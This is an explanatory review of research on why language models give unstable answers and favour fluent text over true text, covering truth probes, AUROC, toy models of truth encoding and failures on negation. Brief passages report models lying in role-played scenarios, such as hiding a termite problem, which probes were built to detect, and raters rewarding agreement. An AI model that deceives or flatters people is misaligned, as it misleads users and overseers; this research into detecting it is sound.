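# Why language models lack stable internal representations and favour local fluency over factual soundness

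## What do "unstable representation" and "fluency over accuracy" mean?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting what comes next. They can answer a short factual question correctly, then get it wrong when the question is reworded. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, give an example from Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model correctly answered "Greek" to one question, but answered "English" and "film" to two rewordings with the same meaning. The researchers had turned off random choice in the output, so only the wording differed between runs.

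"English" is the more interesting of the two mistakes because it is the same kind of word as "Greek", so someone who didn't know the fact would have little reason to doubt it. The claim that language models lack stable internal representations concerns what changed inside the model when the wording changed. Their preference for local fluency over factual soundness is meant to explain why the wrong answer looked as good as the right one. Both claims are hard to understand without some idea of how the models work.

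### From text to the next token

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) includes the test item "Homeland originally aired on", an unfinished sentence about a television series. At this stage, "aired" gets the same list in this sentence as in any other.

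The lists then pass through a stack of layers (Qwen2.5-3B has 36). Each layer does two things at each token. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "on" can pick up that the sentence is about *Homeland*. A feed-forward step then transforms what has collected at that one token. Both steps add their result to the list and leave what was there in place. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is a hidden state, or activation. Roughly:

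hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Every layer adds to the same sum, so information added by an early layer may remain at the final layer even if no later layer uses it. This matters for the experiments on truth.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more matrix and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

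p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose the tokens for three television networks have logits of 5, 4 and 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At T = 1 the three probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%. At T = 0.5 they are about 88%, 12% and almost zero. Sampling means drawing a token at random with those probabilities, and greedy decoding means always taking the most probable one. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next. In ordinary generation it never goes back to change a token, so every later prediction has to fit the existing text.

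The same output matrix also works approximately on the hidden states of earlier layers, so it can show how an answer develops. Yu and colleagues used it to compare the log-probabilities of the first tokens of the right and wrong answers at each layer. In the three cases they show, the original and reworded questions gave similar results through the early and middle layers. In the late layers, the model moved towards the right answer on the original question and away from it on the reworded one. Yu and colleagues treat this comparison as a diagnostic and do not claim to have found the cause, which seems right for three cases.

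Training sets all these matrices. A base model is trained to predict the next token in a large corpus, with its parameters repeatedly adjusted to give the actual next token a higher probability. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes the design as aiming only at the most probable sequence of words. Post-training covers all later training, such as on example conversations, human preference ratings and tasks with graded answers, and turns the base model into an assistant. Chatbots use post-trained models, so a finding about a base model may not apply to them.

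### Reading hidden states with a probe

Nobody can look at a few thousand numbers and see whether they encode "true". Researchers train a probe instead, which is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, gives the linear form:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W and b are the probe's learned parameters, and g turns the result into a prediction. To look for a representation of truth, researchers run a model on many true and false statements, save the hidden state at a chosen layer (often for the last token), and fit W and b so that true statements score high. They then test the probe on statements they held back. With only two labels, W is a single direction in the space of hidden states, called a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

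Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones, which does happen when researchers move a probe to new material. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe can have an AUROC of 1 and still mislabel half the statements if the cut-off between "true" and "false" is in the wrong place.

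A high AUROC shows that the information is in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a hidden state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical analysis, distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that later layers can use. A carefully chosen probe can be evidence of both, but whether later layers do use the information is a separate question. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that the probe cannot decode.

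A probe may also detect a feature that only correlates with truth in its training statements, an objection from Levinstein and Herrmann that the same analysis discusses. For example, if the false statements in a set contained "not" more often, a probe that detected negation would seem to detect truth until someone tested it on a different set.

*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes a further worry, that a large probe can "learn the task" itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe and reveals little about the model. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), an earlier review, records a common view that linear probes reveal features the network uses, while complex ones risk inferring features it does not. The warning about complex probes is fair, but the confidence in linear ones is excessive, since a linear probe can detect information the network doesn't use as easily as information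 it does.

One way to check whether a probe is solving the problem by itself is to change the task and see whether the probe adapts. Charles Jin of MIT ran such a test, according to Communications of the ACM. He trained a language model on programs in Karel, a simple robot-control language, and used a probe to read off details such as the direction the robot faced. He then changed what the Karel instructions meant. A probe that was solving the problem by itself should have adapted to the new meanings, but this one did not, which suggests that the model was tracking the robot. Showing that a model *uses* a direction, though, requires an intervention such as steering, in which a researcher adds the direction to the hidden states while the model runs and checks whether the output changes.

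### What can be unstable

A representation of truth is stable if the same method of reading it keeps working when conditions change. People who call representations unstable mean different kinds of change, and evidence about one kind does not establish whether a representation is stable under another.

One possible change is in the subject or task. A probe trained on statements about cities may not work on statements about chemistry, and a probe that works on bare statements may fail on answers to questions. Such failures would suggest that the model has separate local representations rather than a general one.

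Another kind of instability appears when the wording changes but the facts do not. *Say It Another Way* (2025) gives an example from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. A passage describes two people arriving at a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and the model is asked who could not understand the discussion. The passage gives no clue, so the correct answer is "can't answer". The model picked that answer when the arrival was described in the active voice, but picked the man in the wheelchair when it was described in the passive. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that models' internal representations of truth also degrade under superficial edits.

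The context can also change while the question stays word for word the same. For example, a user's false claim or a misleading document might come before it. Wording and context interact, which makes them hard to study separately. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examines whether models answer from memory or from a conflicting statement in the prompt. One possessive phrasing of the question strongly pushed models away from the prompt's version, but it had the opposite effect when 128 tokens of filler text were added. Phrasing had large effects in every modern family among the 31 models studied, in both base and post-trained models.

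Much of this evidence concerns unstable answers, which are not the same as unstable representations. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-4.1, with sampling switched off. Rewording the questions usually changed overall accuracy by less than five points, but the individual grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed much more. For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, majority-vote accuracy across the wordings exactly matched accuracy on the original wording, yet 23% of the questions had a different grade, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Faghih and colleagues therefore count separately the questions a model gets right in at least one wording and those it gets right in all of them. For some models the first count is well above ordinary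 accuracy, sometimes by about 30 points.

All of that can happen without a change in the model's internal representation of the fact. If the right token has a logit of 5.0 and a wrong one has 4.9, even a slight preference for a word that suits the tone of the question can change the choice. Sampling can change the answer even when the input stays the same. Phrasing also affects benchmark results, because a common way to score a multiple-choice test is to check the probability the model assigns to each option as the author worded it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) argues that a model can know the fact and still be marked wrong because it favours another phrasing.

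A model can also give a wrong answer without having lost the correct one, which it still produces under other conditions. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed models with false corrections until they accepted a wrong answer, then asked the original question again. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when the whole argument was still in the context, and in 42 of 46 when only the question and a neutral acknowledgement came before. The difference was not statistically reliable for the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested.

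A model's internal representation can also change while its answer stays the same. Different hidden states can lead to the same top token, so a probe fitted to one wording may fail on another that the model still answers correctly. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* therefore distinguishes brittle performance from brittle knowledge, and found that representations were no more stable on benchmarks where the model usually answers correctly. Repeated correct answers also don't guarantee that a model will stay correct when the context changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the model named Marcelo Viana every time until it saw simulated peers agree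 on Jacob Palis. Its representation of the fact may have changed, or it may only have repeated the peers' answer. We can't tell which from the answers alone, and Dutta and colleagues likewise say of their own results that identifying an internal representation takes separate evidence.

### Fluency, soundness and hallucination

Text is locally fluent when each word fits the words before it. In a language model, this fit corresponds to the probability of each token given all the earlier ones, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole passage. "Local" means that tokens are scored one at a time, not that the model uses only the last few words. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a passage, and it is high when the text is unlike the model's training data.

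Factual soundness depends on whether the whole statement matches the world, and nothing in the product of probabilities checks this. After "Homeland originally aired on", the names of a dozen American networks fit the grammar and the subject, but only one is correct. The correct name may well have the highest probability, because the model learned from text that contains many true sentences. But where the patterns in that text are thin or point elsewhere, a false name can fit just as well. One error can also lead to another. Once the model has given the mathematician's first name as "Jacob", "Palis" is the fluent continuation, and "Viana" would look like a mistake.

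Hallucination is the usual word for the result, though people use it loosely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to output that is fluent on the surface but incorrect, weakly grounded, incoherent or misleading. The paper also cites surveys that found no consistent usage in the research literature, and an objection from Hicks and colleagues that the word suggests misperception where the model is merely indifferent to truth. Usage varies partly because some researchers check an output against a source document (faithfulness) and others check it against the world (factuality). "Fluency over accuracy" concerns hallucination in the narrow factual sense of a fluent, plausible output that is false, which excludes gibberish and answers such as "I don't know".

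The claim is that the internal features marking a statement as true shift with subject, wording and context, and that the model favours words that fit best over words that are true when the two differ. One explanation is the training objective. Müller and colleagues cite a statistical argument by Kalai and colleagues that confident falsehoods follow predictably from how developers train and score models. Another explanation is recall. Faghih and colleagues suggest, without having measured it, that equivalent questions land in different regions of the representation space and trigger different retrieval paths to the same stored fact. A third is how the model selects its output, since always taking the most probable token may, as Communications of the ACM reports, pass over a better answer. A fourth is post-training, since human raters tend to reward responses that agree with them. Several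 of these could be true together, but they lead to different predictions. If post-training is the main cause, base models should do better than the assistants made from them. If recall is the main cause, the right answer should often appear when the question is reworded.

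## Do language models represent truth, and how could predicting words teach them to?

Those explanations are easier to weigh if we know whether a model represents truth at all. Between late 2022 and late 2023, three research groups found that they could separate true statements from false ones using only a model's hidden states. It isn't obvious why training would make this possible, since next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting the false sentences in its corpus as much as the true ones.

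### The first probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They wrote out each yes-no question with both answers and ran both versions through the model. Their method, contrast-consistent search, fits a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true (p⁺ for "yes", p⁻ for "no") and minimises

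[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Across ten datasets and five models, the probe's accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In several datasets, the task was to identify the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article, so "true" often meant "correctly labelled". GPT-J, the only one of the five models built like today's chatbots, reached just 61.7%.

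In a smaller test in the same paper, which may matter more, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA's hidden states was 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8% with them.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activations. They used 6,084 labelled statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning the subject matter. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model (OPT-6.7B or Llama 2 7B, both from Meta). The best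 layer of OPT gave 81% on cities but 62% on chemical elements. The same kind of classifier got 54% from the embeddings of BERT, an older language model. Because the classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, it may have learned to separate true from false itself instead of detecting a distinction the model already represented, though testing on a new topic reduces this concern.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a much simpler probe on Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They took the average hidden state of the true statements and subtracted the average of the false ones:

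θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark used very easy statements. They included negated ones because earlier probes had failed on "not". In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89 in the 70B model. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets like that one, so likelihood alone can't explain the truth probes' accuracy.

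Marks and Tegmark then added the direction θ to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. One such direction scored 0.85 in the 13B model, and 0.97 when they subtracted it from true statements. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, at least when a prompt asks it to judge statements. However, a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same two tests, and they had no explanation for this.

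### Why truth might help with prediction

Azaria and Mitchell suggested why a model trained on next-token prediction would have such a direction. A writer is fairly likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by saying that this is an old misconception, whereas text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. A sentence's truth therefore affects what comes next, so a model can predict better if it represents whether the sentence is true.

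In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) developed a related idea into a testable theory. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. In Azaria and Mitchell's account, false statements lead to corrections rather than more falsehoods, but in both accounts the truth of one sentence helps predict the next.

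Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this clustering in a corpus that Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) built for *MAVEN-FACT*. Annotators had marked each event in an article as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or something in between. Ravfogel and colleagues kept 71,274 certain judgments from 2,913 articles. Of these judgments, 2.09% were that the event had not happened. If such events were scattered independently, two events from the same article would both be marked this way about 0.044% of the time (2.09% squared). The actual rate was 0.09%, roughly twice as high, and the share of events marked this way varied 23% more between articles than chance would produce.

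The check shows that events labelled "certain-false" cluster within articles, but the label doesn't identify false statements. Li and colleagues told annotators to judge only from the text, so "certain-false" means that the article presents an event as not having happened. An accurate report that a coup failed and nobody died would contain several such events and no false statements. Lies may plausibly cluster too, but we can't confirm this from MAVEN-FACT.

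### What one hidden bit is worth

To study the incentive by itself, Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy language in which every text has four tokens:

x  y  x′  y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject has one correct attribute, written g(x). A hidden bit T determines whether the whole text is true. With probability ρ (the truth rate), T = 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T = 0, and the generator picks both attributes at random from the language's K attributes. Truth does not affect style or vocabulary, so the only clue to T is whether the first attribute matches the first subject.

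A model's loss on a token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token. Suppose a model has memorised every fact and now has to predict y′.

If the model ignores T, its best prediction gives the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/K and each wrong one (1 − ρ)/K. When K is large, its loss is about −log₂ ρ on a true text and log₂ K − log₂(1 − ρ) on a false one.

If the model has inferred T from the first pair, it can predict g(x′) with certainty on a true text, so its loss is zero. On a false text, every attribute is equally likely, so its loss is log₂ K.

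Tracking T therefore saves −log₂ ρ bits on each true text and −log₂(1 − ρ) bits on each false one. Weighting each saving by how often it occurs gives

average saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) = H(ρ)

which is the binary entropy of ρ, or how uncertain the bit was to begin with.

| Truth rate ρ | Saved on a true text | Saved on a false text | Average saving H(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
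| 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

The incentive to represent truth nearly disappears when false texts are rare. When 99% of texts are true, the incentive is less than a tenth as large as when half are true, and about four fifths of it comes from the 1% that are false.

H(ρ) is also an upper bound, because it assumes that neighbouring claims are always true together or false together. The link is much weaker in MAVEN-FACT, where another event from the same article as a certain-false event is also certain-false only about 4% of the time. By a rough calculation from those figures, one event's label gives about 0.0003 bits of information about another's, compared with about 0.15 bits if all the labels in an article matched. A model can get more information by pooling evidence over a whole page (these articles average 24 labelled events each).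 But if false statements cluster as loosely as denials do, ordinary text gives a model only a small incentive to represent truth.

### How a single layer can separate true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained the smallest transformer that could exploit this, with one attention layer, a normalisation step and no feed-forward step. Every subject and attribute has an input vector e and an output vector u, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Attention is fixed, so each token receives the average of itself and the tokens before it, after multiplication by a learned matrix W. Training gave W this structure:

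W eₓ = −α₁ eₓ + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

A subject adds the output vector of its remembered attribute and subtracts its own input vector. An observed attribute adds the input vector of the subject it belongs to and subtracts its own output vector. The Greek letters are positive strengths, which all equal 1 in the example below.

For "the capital of France, Paris", the sum is

(−France + Paris) + (France − Paris) = 0

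The remembered attribute cancels against the observed one. For "the capital of France, Rome", it is

(−France + Paris) + (Italy − Rome)

and nothing cancels. Four vectors of length 1 are left at right angles, with a squared length of 4.

The hidden state at the attribute's token also contains that token's own vector and one marking its position, each with a squared length of 1. Averaging over two tokens halves the sum above. The squared length of the hidden state is therefore 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. (The paper's appendix omits the division by 4 and gets 6, but the argument still holds.)

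At this stage a linear probe can't separate true pairs from false ones. The hidden states for France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same total as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Any linear score therefore has the same sum over the two true pairs as over the two false ones, so no cut-off can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below.

Normalisation changes this by dividing each hidden state by its length. The position vector's share, which was 1 in both cases, becomes 1/√2 (about 0.71) for a true pair and 1/√3 (about 0.58) for a false one. A probe can then separate them perfectly by applying a cut-off of 0.64 to this number.

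The same cancellation makes the next prediction sharper. At "Churchill's nationality", attention averages over three tokens, and "British" scores 1/3 before normalisation whatever came earlier (ignoring what the position terms add). No other token scores as high after "Paris", but after "Rome" the uncancelled vector for "Paris" also scores 1/3. The hidden state is also longer after "Rome", so normalisation reduces the score for "British" to 0.24, compared with 0.27 after a true pair. The model therefore gives a memorised answer a higher probability when the earlier text matches what it has memorised.

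### Facts first, truth later

The model has to memorise facts before this mechanism can work, because it needs something to compare the observed attribute with. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this order when they trained all of a one-layer model, including its embeddings and attention, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a truth rate of 0.99. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. For thousands of batches after that, it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even on false texts. At about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true from false, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident in the correct attribute on false texts. By then it had seen about a million examples, only about 10,000 of them false.

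Higher truth rates delayed the second phase, but it still occurred at a rate of 0.999, where H(ρ) is about 0.01 bits. A weak incentive was evidently enough, given a perfect correlation and enough training. With no false texts, the separation never appeared in the fully trained model, although the simplified theory had predicted it would. This is probably because the model learns to attend only to the current subject and then has no access to the earlier pair.

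The pattern also held in small transformers with feed-forward layers, trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. Ravfogel and colleagues paired true sentences with other true ones and false with false, so the correlation still came from their design rather than from web text. They trained on one relation at a time, such as where a person works, so it is unclear whether a single direction would have represented truth across several relations.

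Pretrained models are the harder test of this hypothesis. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they added three times the difference between the model's average "true" and "false" hidden states at layer 11, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the first is fairly weak support because it would also fit a model that simply imitates the pattern in its prompt.

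They also tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released versions from many stages of training. Each input had four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. The probe had to classify this context as true or false. The entropy gap measures how much more uncertain the model's prediction of the last word was after false context than after true context.

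| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Memorisation does develop first, but there is no sharp second phase, and the probe improves long before memorisation levels off. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because training keeps exposing a real model to new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation produces the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. So the incentive may also apply to real models, but the one-layer mechanism apparently doesn't, at least not to Pythia.

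Newer models show the same slow growth. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) covers OLMo-3, another family with public checkpoints, using a million labelled examples. In the 7B model, the error of a truth probe fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the finished base model. In the 32B model it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072.

### What "true" means in these results

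In the toy language, the true attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in training. The model has no other access to the world. If a corpus named Sydney as the capital of Australia more often than Canberra, the same mechanism would lead a model to treat Canberra as the error. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a similar limit in their own work. Because they use simple, uncontroversial statements, they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

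*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test of whether models distinguish what is true from what sounds true. The prompt gives examples that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims are common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that relies on what sounds true should do badly. Over pre-training, models switched back and forth between the two behaviours instead of steadily improving. The test measures outputs, not hidden states, so this result doesn't contradict the falling probe errors in OLMo-3. It does mean that a better score on ordinary true and false statements is poor evidence that a model has learned to distinguish what is true from what sounds true.

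The toy model also makes falsehood unrealistically easy to spot. Its errors are random, while people's errors are usually plausible and often repeated, so a model can memorise them as facts. It has only one relation, so a subject never has both a birthplace and a nationality. Its facts also don't constrain one another, whereas in real text "A is in B" and "B is in C" together imply that A is in C. Ravfogel and colleagues list most of these gaps and present their mechanism as one possible route.

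### Truth as a kind of speaker

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, had already proposed that models could learn to represent truth by modelling who is writing. Text on the internet comes from many sources, and the reliable ones share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that groups these sources into a truthful "persona" can infer from the context what kind of writer produced the text, and then continue it as that writer would.

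With at most about 70% accuracy, a linear probe could predict whether Alpaca, an assistant made from Meta's LLaMA, would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, using only the model's hidden states from the question. Something in the question evidently affected whether the answer would be truthful, though that could be a false assumption as easily as a persona.

Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge, and training on untruthful answers cut them to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary question-answer sets gave no improvement. The gain may not show that the model became more truthful in general because, as they note, the right answer to a TruthfulQA question is often "no", and a model could learn that without learning anything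 about truth. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, with margins of about 11 points either way. Untruthful training lowered it to 31%, so there is stronger evidence that untruthfulness carries over to other questions than that truthfulness does.

Their cleaner experiment used arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one (addition and subtraction, say), and several simulated authors wrote equations. In one version, some authors were reliable on every operator and others on none. In the other, each author was reliable on a different few. Small transformers trained on the first version applied an author's reliability to an operator that author had never used in the training data. Those trained on the second showed no clear pattern, and even tended to give false answers for the most reliable author. Both datasets contained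 all the true answers, so the difference came from whether authors who were reliable on one operator were also reliable on the others.

Probes on the model with consistent authors could also recover both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever author's text the model was continuing. They were 92% to 100% accurate for the true answer and 79% to 96% for the false one, well above the scores for an unrelated operation. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the author. If larger models work this way, a conversation that gives the model a role might change which answer it produces.

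The two accounts overlap a good deal, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe theirs as a simple way to quantify the persona idea. The accounts differ over what information the model needs. In the arithmetic experiment, a token named the author of every equation, whereas in real text the style would have to identify the author. A truth direction still formed in the toy language, which has no authors or style, so surface cues are not strictly necessary. But real text has plenty of them, and a model could lower its loss by learning the cues, the comparison with memorised facts, or both. A direction that depended on style should fail on false statements written in an encyclopedic tone. If the direction depended on memorised facts instead, it should still work on those statements but fail on facts too rare for the model to have memorised.

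## Is there one internal representation of truth or several?

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier worked on topics it had never seen in training, which suggested that a model represents truth in the same way whatever the subject. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the classifier on negated statements, inserting "not" so that true statements became false and false ones true. The classifier had been trained only on affirmative statements, and Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that it lost roughly 20% of its accuracy. The tests used LLaMA 30B, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of the work. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had found only a correlate of truth.

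If a model has one truth direction, researchers could fit a probe to easy statements and use it to check hard ones. If each subject or type of sentence has its own direction, they would need new labelled examples for every new use, and nobody can supply those for open questions.

### Why "not" breaks a probe

Marks and Tegmark saw how the failure arises by following statements about cities through the layers of Llama 2 13B. In early layers, the line from false to true statements points in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements. In later layers the two lines are at right angles, and later still they point the same way. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model represents both truth and a second feature, which might be close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether the sentence affirms or denies that Paris is in France, so association correlates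 positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. The comparison with memorised facts in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model would produce a feature of this sort.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put the idea into an equation. The hidden state for a statement on topic i is roughly

h ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μᵢ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true and false statements, but negation reverses their order, so false negated statements lie further along it than true negated ones.

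Subtracting the average false statement from the average true one gives 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe that has only seen affirmative statements therefore points along t_G + t_P. When a researcher applies it to negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false ones is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

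The probe works on negated statements only if t_G is longer than t_P. If the two vectors are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks the false ones above the true ones.

All three cases occur in a single model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it almost always scored false statements above true ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G only about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each. By layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P, and in the middle layers the probe worked on negated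 statements too. Probes for simple facts also grew more alike from there on, as they would if the model were converging on one direction.

Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of a slightly earlier version of the model, and Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a passing stage in the computation. That is fair for the balance between the two directions, though the same equation fits the other layers if the lengths of t_G and t_P can change. Association fits the early probes better than "sentence polarity", the description Poulis and colleagues give. A feature that only marked the presence of "not" couldn't separate true affirmative statements from false ones, and the early probes do that almost perfectly.

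Scale seems to matter as well as depth. Marks and Tegmark compared statements of the form "x is larger than y" with statements of the form "x is smaller than y". In Llama 2 13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two sets, while in the 70B model they separated in a common direction. In the 7B model, the statements mostly clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

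The general direction, t_G, works over a fairly wide range. Bürger and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.98 along it for affirmative and negated statements together, and the AUROC stayed close to 1 on topics they had left out of the fit. They found similar pairs of directions in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also built a classifier from simple statements alone and tested it on role-played conversations, such as one where an estate agent has a reason to hide a termite problem. It correctly sorted about 94% of 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The model had produced 208 replies, but the first author excluded half of them by hand as ambiguous.

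However, when Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it failed on other topics. So the model also had features that correlated with truth for cities alone, and Bürger and colleagues say only that the truth subspace has *at least* two dimensions.

### When the task changes

Azizian and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between question sets, which differ more than a statement and its negation. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each set, they trained a probe to predict whether an answer was right from the model's hidden state at the end of that answer. Probes transferred fairly well among the general-knowledge sets, but those for biology and mathematics transferred poorly. Results were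 similar for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

Training on more varied data did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six of the sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh, and no weighted sum of the six separate probes made up the difference. A more elaborate probe, which routed each input among 16 small networks, did no better than a linear one. This makes a probe's cut-off unreliable on a new task. With the default cut-off, the probes classified 34% of wrong answers as correct on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of the tests. A stricter way of setting the cut-off reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

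These probes had to detect the model's own wrong answers, whereas those of Bürger and colleagues classified statements written by researchers. The model has probably memorised something that contradicts a written statement such as "Paris is in Australia", but it may contain nothing that contradicts its own wrong answer. The probe then has to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could easily differ between trivia and arithmetic. Failure on this task is therefore weak evidence against a general direction for the truth of statements.

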